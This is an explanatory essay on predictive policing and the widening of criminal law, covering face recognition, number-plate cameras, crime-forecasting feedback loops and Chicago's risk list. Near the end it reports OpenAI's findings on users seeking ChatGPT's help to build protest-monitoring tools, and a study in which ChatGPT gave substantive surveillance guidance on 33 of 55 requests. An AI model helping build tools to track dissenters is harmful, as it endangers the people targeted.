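# Predictive policing and the widening of criminal law: how surveillance systems come to enforce new offences

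## What do predictive policing and widening the criminal law mean?

In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament banned marches that depict or promote homosexuality and made taking part in one an infraction, a minor offence that carries a fine. The same amendments let police use face recognition to identify an unknown suspect in any infraction case. Previously, the law allowed this only for infractions that could lead to detention. The register of faces already existed and consists of templates made from identity-card, passport and driving-licence photographs, according to the *Legal analysis* of the amendments by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups.

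Predictive policing means using statistics or machine learning on police and other data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. Police in the United States, China, Denmark and the Netherlands adopted some version of it during the 2010s. Widening the criminal law means expanding the range of conduct or people that the authorities act against. The two are connected because the records police gather to fight existing offences are still there when a parliament adds a new one.

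The Hungarian face register is part of the country's surveillance infrastructure, meaning the sensors, databases, identity records and search tools that let a state find out who did what, where and when. The register makes no forecasts, but forecasting software draws on the same material.

### Forecasts, cameras and searches

Place-based forecasting uses records of the type, location and time of past crimes. Software looks for patterns in these records and marks the streets or blocks where it estimates that more crimes will happen, often during a particular shift, and commanders send patrols there. The software does not name individuals. Its forecasts can differ little from summaries of past crime. For example, researchers who examined the weekly heat maps of Colombia's national police argued that part of the method only showed where crime had concentrated before.

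Person-based forecasting produces a name, a score or a flag. In the European Union, authorities use a version of it on airline passengers, running passenger name records (the booking data that airlines hold) through automated checks that select travellers for further scrutiny. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) treats this as mass surveillance and stresses the base rate fallacy. Suppose that ten passengers in a million are planning a serious crime, and that the software catches all ten but wrongly flags one innocent passenger in a thousand. It then flags about a thousand innocent people along with the ten guilty ones, so about 99 in 100 flagged passengers are innocent. Even if a flag only prompts a second look, that look is itself a police action, and the thousand innocent passengers may never learn the criteria, which authorities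 can keep secret on law-enforcement grounds.

Both forms differ from ordinary surveillance and from searching records after a crime. Ordinary surveillance records what happens, as when a camera films a square whether or not anyone expects trouble there. Place-based forecasting collects no new data itself, but commanders use it to decide where to send officers and cameras. Detectives investigating a crime start from a known event, such as a robbery at a petrol station, and work backwards through footage and number-plate logs to a person. They may identify the wrong driver, but the robbery took place. Person-based forecasting starts from data about someone's past and predicts a crime that nobody has committed and perhaps nobody will.

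In live facial recognition, software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of wanted people. Police can also search recorded images afterwards. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits most police use of live recognition in public places but allows later searches, which it treats as high-risk. A search counts as live unless there is a significant delay, and the European Commission's guidelines consider a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place. EDRi argues on that basis that the Hungarian amendments permit live recognition, since police could check their footage while a march is still under way.

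### How an enforcement category widens

An enforcement category is any class of conduct or people that the authorities act against, whether it is defined by a criminal offence, a minor infraction, an official designation or a risk label. The term is broader than "offence" because surveillance does not depend on offences. *Formalising Surveillance and Identity* (2014) describes in abstract terms a surveillance system that observes people and objects in space and time, classifies their behaviour into attributes, and identifies those that have some of the attributes. The attributes must be precise, but they need not involve wrongdoing. The same number-plate camera can help to pick out stolen cars, cars that have overstayed in a car park, or cars that stood outside a certain meeting hall on a certain evening, depending on the attribute chosen.

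A category can widen when a legislature creates an offence, such as Hungary's infraction of attending a banned march. It can also widen by designation, an official decision that a group is extremist, terrorist or banned, which makes supporting or belonging to the group an offence. Russia's Supreme Court did this in November 2023 when it declared an "international LGBT movement" extremist, exposing people to charges under existing extremism provisions in the criminal code. Finally, a category can widen through a risk label that leads to police action without any offence, as when border police question a traveller because software flagged the booking.

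These routes differ in how much people outside government can see. A parliament has to publish a text and hold a vote, even if the process takes less than 24 hours, as it did in Hungary. A designation can sharply increase the number of people the criminal code covers without changing its text. A risk label may depend on a threshold in software or on the wording of a rule that few people read.

Sweden has gradually expanded the group of people its security service can monitor on the basis of risk alone. In Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi traces the Swedish rules on preventive surveillance, which covers phone-tapping and similar measures outside any criminal investigation. An act of 1973 allowed it against foreigners whom the state wanted to deport as suspected members of terrorist organisations but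 could not safely send home, usually three people a year at most. Official inquiries in 1988 and 1989 refused to extend it further. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and those in Madrid and London, the government returned to the idea, and an act of 2007 gave the security service a wider mandate where there were "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit certain serious crimes. Evidence of that sort proved hard to find, and since 2015 a "significant risk" has been enough. The test is lower still for someone who belongs to an organisation that poses such a risk, though none of these changes made membership an offence.

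Categories can also shrink. Bayer (2026) reported in *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* in October that Hungary's new parliament had voted 139 to 51 to reform the child-protection law behind the march ban, and that human-rights advocates still saw gaps. The face register is based on a separate 2015 statute.

### Old acts and old records

The principle of legality forbids a state from punishing anyone for an act that was not clearly an offence when it was committed. Lawyers often state it in Latin as *nullum crimen, nulla poena sine lege*, meaning "no crime and no punishment without a law". Human-rights treaties and many constitutions contain it.

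The best-known justification for requiring offences to be clearly defined in advance is fair warning. People can only avoid committing an offence that already exists. The German jurist Paul Johann Anselm von Feuerbach, who gave the rule's Latin formula its modern form at the start of the nineteenth century, tied this to deterrence, since a threat cannot deter people who have never heard it. The rule also restrains governments. Without it, ministers could look up what their opponents did last year and make it a crime. Clarity matters for much the same reason, because a vague offence leaves police and judges to decide afterwards what it covered.

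All of this concerns punishment, but much of what police do with records is not punishment, so it helps to distinguish retroactive laws from retrospective searches. A retroactive law attaches new legal consequences to acts that people did before it passed. In a retrospective search, police search stored records to find out about past conduct, and they can do this without a retroactive law.

If a country bans a political party on 1 June and makes it punishable to have been a member in March, the law is retroactive and breaks the principle of legality. If the ban covers only membership from 1 June onwards, nobody can be charged for having been a member in March. But police who have the March membership list, or phone-location records from a March rally, can use them in June to decide whom to visit or put on a watchlist. Someone who left the party on 31 May has broken no law, but can still be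 among the first people they visit.

Some laws do more than let the state look up old conduct, but do not clearly punish it. For example, Parliament might bar former members of a group from public employment. Such a law is retroactive because it attaches a new consequence to an old act, but whether it violates the principle of legality depends on whether a court regards the bar as a penalty.

Old records can show what someone did or, as in Hungary's case, only who someone is. People who had handed over a picture for a driving licence years earlier had done nothing that the 2025 law covered. The picture only let police put a name to a face they later filmed at a march.

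### Function creep

Critics often call such reuse function creep, usually meaning the gradual use of a system or dataset for purposes other than the one for which the authorities introduced it. The Dutch publication *Function creep and privacy* similarly defines it as adding new functions to systems intended for other purposes, or linking systems and data that had different functions. Almost any useful technology would meet this definition.

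Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep" as a criticism, but Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch scholar of law and technology, found none that had analysed it. In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), he defines it as a change in the proper activity of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". Growth alone does not qualify. A police force that doubles its number-plate cameras to find twice as many stolen cars has a bigger system of the same kind. Koops distinguishes creep from innovation by whether those responsible sufficiently acknowledge that the system has become something different. With creep they do not, because each step looks like a continuation of the last, and so the discussion that the change calls for does not take place. The definition leaves open whether the new use is wrong, but implies that someone should justify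 it.

The Swedish history fits this pattern closely. When the government proposed the 2007 act, it cited the rules of the 1970s as a precedent and presented the new powers as no great departure, although legislators had accepted those rules only because they affected so few people. Naarttijärvi's Verfassungsblog essay also describes a related pattern, the safeguard rollback, in which the purpose of a power stays largely the same while legislators weaken the protections around it, usually on the ground that the protections make the power hard to use. The lower threshold of 2015 is an example. In 2019 the government also lifted a bar on giving the police signals intelligence about matters already under criminal investigation, and replaced it with a rule against using the material in those investigations.

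The Hungarian amendments fit Koops's sense of creep less well, because Parliament changed the law by open statute and rights groups objected. If any part of them counts as creep, it is the extension of face search from infractions punishable by detention to all infractions. This looks like a threshold adjustment, but it brings in offences such as jaywalking.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz objects to treating function creep as an exception. Developers build face recognition and similar systems so that others can repurpose them, so calling each new use a lapse wrongly assumes that designers once controlled how the systems would be used. Even the expectation of a new use can do harm. When the World Food Programme, the United Nations food-aid agency, announced a partnership with the data-analysis firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the government,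 although Palantir had no access to personal data. Kornweitz's objection weakens the view that good design will keep a system to its original task. It is less of a problem for Koops's definition, which depends on whether anybody acknowledged the change, however common such changes are.

Data protection law addresses creep through purpose limitation, which allows an organisation that collected data for one purpose to use them for another only under set conditions. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the new purpose must not be incompatible with the original one. Kornweitz points out that it is often unclear what counts as incompatible, and that broad police and intelligence mandates can override the rule. The rule also does not restrict new uses that fall within the original purpose. The Hungarian statute on the face register lists the detection of infractions among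 its aims, which already covers any infraction parliament adds later.

### Two claims about surveillance and the law

The enforcement claim is that surveillance makes new offences easier to enforce, and the legislative claim is that it makes parliaments and officials more likely to create them. The two are easily confused, but the first could be true even if the second is false.

The two claims also need different evidence. A single case can support the enforcement claim if it shows that police used a system they already had, how many people they found with it, and what they would have done without it. Supporting the legislative claim requires working out whether lawmakers would have created the offence if police had not had the system. Hungary passed its face-register statute a decade before the march ban, and the government said the ban was meant to protect children, according to *Hungary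 amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*, by the law firm CMS. Ministers might not have made marching an infraction for ordinary participants if they had thought police could not identify them, or they might have passed the ban even if police could only take names in the street.

Scholars disagree about whether technology or people drive the spread of surveillance. Bøge and Lauritsen's *Reassembling surveillance creep* describes a common view that surveillance technologies spread through society by a logic of their own, and also discusses Dahl and Sætnan, who attribute the spread to the creativity of users. Limiting what the state builds would eventually limit the criminal law too if technology drives the process, but if the people in charge drive it, dismantling a database would slow the police without stopping the creation of new offences.

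## How does a surveillance system built for one offence come to enforce another?

A police force that uses number-plate cameras to find stolen cars relies on six steps. The cameras photograph every passing car, because nobody can tell which are stolen until software has read the plates (collection). The vehicle register links each plate to a registered keeper (identification). A database keeps the plate, the place and the time (storage). Software compares each new plate with a list of cars reported stolen (the rule). When it finds a match, it sends the location to a patrol (the alert), and officers stop the car (the response).

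Suppose parliament then bans an organisation and makes it an offence to attend its meetings. Police want to know who drove to a particular hall one evening. The cameras on the surrounding streets have already photographed the cars, the register has the keepers' names, and the database still holds the records if the meeting was recent. An officer has to write one new search, for plates that passed those cameras between seven and eight o'clock, and a commander has to decide whether to stop the drivers, visit them or write to them. The cameras, the register and the database don't have to change, because only the search rule referred to theft.

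A surveillance system built for one offence can be used to enforce another because it records everybody. A search of number-plate records for visitors to a building returns only cars, so it misses people who came by bus and picks up people who were eating at the restaurant next door. Number-plate cameras cannot help enforce a ban on a book that people read at home. The records a state already holds therefore make some new offences much easier to enforce than others, mainly those that involve going somewhere, paying someone or writing something online.

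*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes a 2023 procurement document from Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district. The town wanted a platform that would, from the start, use its cameras and other sensors to spot illegally parked cars and unlicensed street vendors, and to raise an alarm when crowds gathered. The document did not say what kind of gathering would merit an alarm, and a gathering would not have to be an offence to trigger one. The platform could pass alarms up to the district's "City Brain", an operations centre that also deals with rubbish collection and emergency calls. The document shows what the town wanted, which may differ from what the contractor delivered.

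Moscow introduced its metro face-recognition system, Sfera, as a way for passengers to pay fares, but by 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents over their part in protests, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026). Sfera draws on passport and public-service databases, so the means of identifying people were largely in place before anyone was looking for protesters.

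Joining records is often the most laborious part of building a surveillance system. For *Infrastructure shortcuts*, Marciniak interviewed police analysts in Britain and the United States and employees of companies that sell crime-forecasting software. One developer thought the company could safely publish its prediction algorithm, because the main difficulty lay in the "plumbing" behind it. Police record systems retrieve one file at a time, while forecasting needs all the files at once, and forces record the time of a burglary in different ways. Many British forces moved their records to commercial cloud servers during the lockdowns of 2020, which lets other companies attach their own software to the same data. *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026), by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes a similar consolidation among American suppliers, with Axon, Flock and Motorola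 Solutions each combining products such as cameras, plate readers and emergency-call systems. Once a force has paid to join its records, it can use them to enforce another rule at little extra cost.

### What it costs to find 2,000 people

Suppose, as an illustration, that 2,000 people attend a meeting the government has just outlawed, and police have photographs of the crowd. If an officer needs two hours to identify one person by showing the picture around and checking addresses, identifying everyone takes 4,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for 100 officers. If software proposes a name from a register of faces and an officer needs five minutes to check it, identifying everyone takes about 167 hours, slightly more than a week's work for four officers.

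A commander who could spare only 167 hours would identify 83 people by hand, and would probably choose the organisers. With the register, the same hours are enough to identify everyone who came, so ordinary participants can no longer rely on there being too many of them to be worth finding. Saving this much time might also affect which bans a government thinks worth passing.

However, the saving applies only to identification. If each case then takes ten hours of interviews, paperwork and court time, the total falls by only 16%, from 24,000 hours to about 20,200. Face matching therefore makes little difference to a state that intends to prosecute everyone properly, but a great difference where the response takes little time, such as a fine sent by post, a call to an employer or a home visit. According to Ryan and colleagues, after the 2022 protests in China against Covid lockdowns, police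 traced even people who had covered their faces and had never dealt with an officer, went to their homes and warned them not to protest again.

The five-minute figure also holds only if somebody checks the match with some care. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports which found that analysts using Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommended people in Gaza as targets, spent only 20 seconds on each name, to confirm that the target was male. The army says its analysts verify targets against international law and internal directives. At 20 seconds each, checking the 2,000 names from the meeting would take about 11 hours.

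### When most of the flags are wrong

Police often have no photograph of the meeting and want software to infer who belongs to the group from travel, contacts or purchases. In another illustrative case, a city has 1,000,000 residents, of whom 1,000 belong to a banned group. The software correctly flags 900 members (90%) and wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000 residents (1%). About 8% of the 10,890 people flagged are members because, as with the airline passengers, the people sought are rare. For half the flags to be correct, the error rate among non-members would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

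If police have to prove membership to an independent court, the list is little more than a starting point for investigation. At two hours a person, they would spend nearly 21,800 hours investigating everyone on it and still miss 100 members.

A government that mainly wants to keep people away from the group may be satisfied with the same list. A member has a 90% chance of a police visit and a non-member a 1% chance, so members have a strong reason to leave even though eleven out of twelve visits are to non-members. The mistaken visits may even add to the deterrent, because almost 10,000 people with no connection to the group learn that police are looking and tell their neighbours. Someone who was curious about the group may stay away, and someone with a friend in it may stop calling them.

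Such a government can tolerate only so much error. Every wrong visit uses up officers' time and may turn a loyal or indifferent citizen into an opponent. If the software flagged half the city regardless of what people did, staying out of the group would make no one safer, and the threat would no longer deter people from joining. So the government still has a reason to improve accuracy, but it can stop well short of what a court would require.

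The authorities in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, appear to have accepted a good deal of error. Early versions of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the software that helps police there monitor and arrest people, wrongly classified some residents as high risk, and Ryan and colleagues report that police had orders to follow it without question. Sania and colleagues report that the platform collects data with advanced computer vision but that simple rules determine who is detained. This is consistent with a state that cares more about intimidation than accuracy, or with officials who feared being blamed for letting a dangerous person go.

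### Writing a category as a sentence

A number plate is either on a list or not, but speech is harder to sort. Police who search for support for a banned organisation by keyword will miss supporters who use a nickname for the group and flag journalists who report on it. The alternative used to be a purpose-built classifier. People labelled thousands of posts as supportive or not, and engineers trained a program on the labels and tested it. When the government banned a different organisation, they had to do much of this again.

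A large language model, a general program trained on huge amounts of text, can take the category as a written instruction, such as "Flag posts that express sympathy for this organisation or invite people to its meetings." An officer can extend the category to people who criticise the ban by adding a few words. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, cites findings that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could classify text accurately enough for many practical tasks after seeing a few examples. The paper also cites an earlier warning from other researchers that people could use this ability for "identifying political dissent".

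Language models also let police monitor more text. If an officer takes ten seconds to read a message, reading a million messages a day would occupy about 350 officers on eight-hour shifts. If a model first selects one in a hundred for officers to read, four officers are enough. Previously, most of the million messages would have gone unread, whatever the law allowed, because no force would have employed 350 people to read them.

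Police can now search video for things that no one trained a specific detector to find. The software usually relies on a model trained on many captioned pictures, which converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that are close together when the phrase fits the picture. The search returns the images closest to what the officer typed. Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, gives "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as an example. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that some of the searches American officers have run on Flock cameras mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. Axon's *Detailed Use Case Description* covers a tool that turns plain-English requests into filters for searching stored police evidence. If a party became illegal next year, police could search for its badge without anyone training a new detector, though a general model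 may do badly on a badge it has rarely seen.

Some of the best evidence that people are trying to build such systems for political monitoring comes from OpenAI, which publishes reports on users it has banned from ChatGPT. Four of these reports describe people who appeared to be working for Chinese authorities or selling to them. The tool in *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) was meant, according to its promoters, to read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, find calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass the results to Chinese authorities. The promoters used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code. The model that appeared most often in the code was llama3.1:8b, a small general-purpose model that Meta lets anyone download. If the tool worked as advertised, its makers did not need a classifier specially trained to detect protest.

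OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes two more examples. One user wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan social media for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, and the user would decide what counted. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn early when "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs were travelling. The proposal did not define "high-risk". The accounts in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) asked for nearly the whole chain in one system, which would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store logs, download videos for analysis and send out risk notifications. ChatGPT answered with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data and offered no ideas for collecting it.

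In all these requests, the definition of the category is the vaguest part. Engineers could build everything else and leave officials to decide later who is a key person, and to change that decision as often as they liked.

Banning the accounts does not necessarily stop the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described teams running freely available models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines to monitor and profile people. ChatGPT's refusals are also inconsistent. When Hussain put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT between March and May 2026, it gave substantive guidance on 33. Hussain chose the requests to show what the model might produce, so the figure does not estimate how often it would help a typical user.

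OpenAI saw what these users typed but did not see any of the tools in use, and it could not confirm that a Chinese authority had used them. It thought the cases in its October 2025 report reflected individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it. The reports are therefore good evidence of what tools some people in or near the Chinese security services wanted, but weaker evidence that they had them. They provide little evidence about other governments, whose officials may use different tools or attract less attention from OpenAI's investigators.

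Ryan and colleagues studied policing in China using procurement notices, official announcements and job advertisements. Many local police bureaus announced in 2025 that they had added the language model DeepSeek to their systems, often to assess risk or direct patrols. One bureau in Gansu province said its platform could analyse suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and suppliers both have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the claimed capabilities may be mostly marketing.

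The same study gives two reasons to doubt that a one-sentence instruction to a model is always enough. First, commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly, because there are too few speakers to make better models profitable. The state is paying for better ones instead, partly through a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, with the stated aim of monitoring text, audio and video in those languages. Where a general model does not understand the language, much of the old cost of building a classifier returns. Second, software struggles with satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the party will tolerate, so Chinese internet companies still advertise for human censors with "political acumen". The officer who writes the instruction likewise still needs colleagues to deal with doubtful cases.

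### How far back the records go

How far back police can search when enforcing a new ban depends on the retention period, the time after which an operator deletes a record. In August 2026 Flock cut its default period to seven days, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. If a government keeps plate-camera records for seven days and bans a party on 1 June, police can look up who parked outside the party's office from 25 May. If it keeps them for a year, police can go back to the previous summer, and perhaps through a whole election campaign.

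Location records are among the most revealing because they can show who attended a meeting, but operators often delete them fairly soon. A 2006 European Union directive required phone companies to keep call and location data for between six months and two years, until the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014. Rules now differ between countries.

Payment records usually go back much further. EU rules against money laundering require banks to keep transaction records for five years after a customer relationship ends, so a bank may still have a record of a party membership fee from 2012 if the member never closed the account. These records also include a name and a date, so police do not have to guess whether the person was only passing the hall.

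Phone contacts don't expire. An address book can hold someone its owner last called fifteen years ago next to someone added yesterday, often with nothing to show which is which. If police copy a party member's phone, they may get the names of people who left the party long before the ban, as well as people with no connection to it, such as the member's dentist.

Messages last until somebody deletes them, and an email account can contain twenty years of opinions. End-to-end encryption stops the company that carries a message from reading it, but police who seize either person's phone can read what both wrote. The length of these archives used to give some protection, but a language model can sort old messages as easily as new ones, including by categories nobody had thought of when the messages were written.

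Deleting a record also doesn't delete copies of it. Once an officer exports a week of plate readings to a case file or puts a name on a watchlist, the camera operator's seven-day limit no longer applies to that copy. Police have long kept records in case they prove useful, and Marciniak describes their record systems as archives built for "an imagined future use". Some material never had a retention period. A newspaper photograph of a demonstration ten years ago may show 200 people whom nobody could name when it was printed, and police with a good enough face register could now identify many of them.

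## How does predictive policing turn lawful behaviour into grounds for suspicion?

Forecasts concern crimes that nobody has committed yet, so police who use them have to rely on other facts, most of which involve nothing illegal. Depending on the system, these have included living on a street with a recent burglary, an arrest that ended without charges, a gunshot wound and a high electricity bill.

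American police forces introduced the best-known forecasting systems in the early 2010s, and the main ones had closed by the end of 2023. Most of the evidence on how well forecasting works comes from these systems. Police in Xinjiang built a much larger system, which appears to have relied mainly on written rules rather than the statistics used in America.

### Burglaries as aftershocks

The most prominent place-based product in the United States was PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021. Every day it gave police a set of boxes, each about 500 feet square, where it forecast a certain type of crime during a certain shift. Its makers borrowed the method from earthquake research. A burglary, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a while, partly because burglars go back to streets they know.

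Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the expected rate of crime in one box at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, and the sum adds an amount for every past crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. θ is the number of further crimes each crime is expected to set off, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades. If a box normally has one burglary every 50 days (μ = 0.02 a day), θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 a day, then the expected rate the day after a burglary is about 0.047 a day, more than double the usual figure. After a week it is 0.035, and after a month it is almost back to normal. The software ranks the boxes by expected rate and marks the highest.

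The formula contains nothing about who lives in the box, so PredPol's founders presented it as race-neutral. But tᵢ is the time of a crime that the police recorded. A crime that nobody reports and no officer sees adds nothing to the sum, and victims in the United States report fewer than half of violent and property crimes. An officer who stands in a box and catches someone with drugs adds a bump, which makes the software more likely to send an officer to the same box the next day.

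### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues study this effect with a simple model. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The other district gets no new ball that day, however much crime it had.

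If both districts have the same amount of crime, the officer should end up spending half their time in each, but nothing in the process pushes the split towards half. The long-run split is random, and its odds depend on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a final split of 90 to 10 is as likely as an even one. If it starts with 60 red and 30 black because police used to spend more time in A, patrols will end up somewhere near two to one in favour of A, and later records will seem to justify that split.

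Suppose that a patrol finds a crime on 10% of the days it spends in area A and 11% of the days it spends in area B. A fair division would give B about 52% of patrols. If patrols start with an even split, 1,000 days produce 50 records from A and 55 from B, so B's share of new records is 52%. Those records raise B's share of patrols. Once B gets 60% of patrols, it supplies 62% of new records, and when it gets 90% it supplies nearly 91%. At every stage B's share of the new records is slightly higher than its share of the old ones, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all the patrols go to B.

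The proof establishes where the patrols end up but not how long they take to get there, which is a very long time when the rates are this close. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and never loses any, the split reaches only 60 to 40 after roughly 14,400 records. Software that drops old records moves faster because each new record counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with figures from Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The two busiest districts started with 609 and 379 records and had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The busier one should have received about 57% of patrols, but over the 1,000 days of the simulation it came to receive all of them.

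Calls from the public weaken the loop considerably, because residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports count as much as the crimes officers discover, the same study's formula gives B a final share of about 54% in the 10% and 11% example, close to the correct 52%. The runaway effect may therefore cause only a modest distortion for burglary and car theft, provided that residents of both districts are equally likely to report crimes.

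Hardly anyone rings the police to report having bought drugs, met a member of a banned group or posted an illegal opinion. Unless a neighbour informs, the police find these offences only by looking, so the version of the model without public reports is the realistic one. When such an offence is new, the police also have no past records of it. If they begin by watching the district where they expect a banned party's supporters to live, they will find some there and none elsewhere. A year later the records will show supporters living in that district, and nobody will be able to tell from them whether the police guessed correctly or found people there only because they looked there.

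As a remedy, the same study proposes discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, and more of them where patrols go more often. If 90% of patrols go to one district, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to about the correct split. But the method needs records that distinguish crimes officers found from crimes residents reported, which many forces may not have. It also assumes that officers who look equally hard in two places will find crime in proportion to what is there.

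### Oakland, Plainfield and the trials

The statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac, in *To predict and serve?* (2016), ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime. They compared the records with estimates of actual drug use, made by applying rates from a 2011 national health survey to a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Two largely non-white, low-income parts of the city had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, while estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly. If police had followed the algorithm's choice of targets every day in 2011, black residents would have been exposed to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

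They then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those extra crimes to the data. The forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above those for other places. Since they chose the 20% themselves, the exercise shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

PredPol's defenders pointed out that it did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that drugs were a useful test because health surveys measure drug use independently of police. Critics also objected that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum answered that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that the feedback would occur even if the estimates of where people took drugs were wrong. This is a good defence of the finding about feedback, but the racial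 comparison does depend on those estimates.

It is much less certain that the feedback loop ran in real cities, because it depends on officers following the forecasts, and many ignored them. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), by The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reports that in 11 police departments the arrest rate in a marked area was the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime there that day.

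Plainfield, New Jersey, gave The Markup the most complete data. In 2018 the software produced 23,760 forecasts for this town of about 54,000 people, and officers passed through the predicted areas during the predicted shift only 129 times. The police said even those visits were coincidences. Because patrols could hardly have deterred the crimes, Plainfield was a good place to check accuracy. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 100 of the 23,631 forecasts without a patrol matched a crime of the right type, place and shift, a success rate below 0.5%.

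That percentage understates how well the software did, because residents reported only 336 crimes of the relevant types. Even a perfect set of forecasts, with one match for each crime, would have scored about 1.4%. A better measure is the share of crimes the software anticipated, which was 10% (34 of 336) overall and 14% (20 of 139) for robbery and aggravated assault. By a rough calculation, the boxes for those two crimes covered about 2% of the town at any moment, so they did several times better than boxes placed at random. But officers don't patrol at random, and the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also used the software, wrote in a master's thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

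Forecasting has some support from experiments. PredPol's developers ran a randomised trial with police in Los Angeles, giving officers maps from the software on some days and from a dedicated crime analyst on others. The software correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analyst. Patrols using its maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while those using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) notes that the developers co-wrote the study, and contrasts it with a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood) found no fall in property crime there compared with ordinary hot-spot policing, though the trial may have been too small to detect one and some districts did not carry out the programme as planned.

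In Philadelphia, the criminologist Ratcliffe and colleagues tested whether police could reduce crime in forecast areas by telling officers about them or by sending a dedicated car. Property crime fell by about 31% where a marked car patrolled, but the result was not statistically significant because each area had so few crimes.

According to The Markup (2021), PredPol's founders reported that the arrest rate for people of colour in Los Angeles was about the same with the software as with human analysts. If so, the software did not make bias worse, but the comparison does not show whether the analysts were sending officers to the right places.

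The trials give police a fair reason to send patrols to places with recent burglaries. They provide little evidence about offences that police discover only by looking, because they tested forecasts of crimes that victims usually report. The formula is not restricted to such crimes. Lum noted that in 2016 the research arm of the US Justice Department ran a competition that also required entrants to forecast drug crime.

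Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to Resource Router, SoundThinking's own patrol-planning platform. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code, but it had acquired HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, in 2018. Before it closed, Geolitica was already selling itself as a way to manage patrols, and at least one Californian force bought its cheapest package, which left out the automated forecasts. Many forces now get their maps and patrol suggestions as part of larger police platforms, which suppliers have built by joining records together.

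### Chicago's list

A box on a map affects whoever is in it for one shift. In Chicago, a score could follow a person for years.

From 2012 the Chicago police used a series of models, first called the Strategic Subject List, to estimate who would be involved in a shooting within the next 18 months. The models did not distinguish between people likely to shoot someone and people likely to be shot. In late 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, to warn him against committing further crimes, because he was one of about 400 people on the list.

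Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, studied the 2013 pilot. The model estimated risk from networks of people whom police had arrested together, so a person's score could rise because of a friend's record. It produced a list of 426 people, and the department let district commanders decide what to do about them. The researchers found that people on the list were neither more nor less likely than similar people off it to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings.

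The pilot was meant to protect people who might be shot, but it gave police a list from which to draw suspects. Those arrests were not necessarily mistaken, since some people on the list may have shot someone. Saunders and colleagues add that a person at "very high" risk of homicide might still have only a 1% chance in a year, so the base rate problem of the airline checks arises here too.

The list grew greatly after the pilot, and 399,412 people had a score by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Anyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years received one, even if the offence was minor and non-violent, and even if a court had acquitted them. A person with a gunshot wound and no arrests received no score, because the department had no identification number for victims.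 For someone with an arrest, however, being shot factored into the score.

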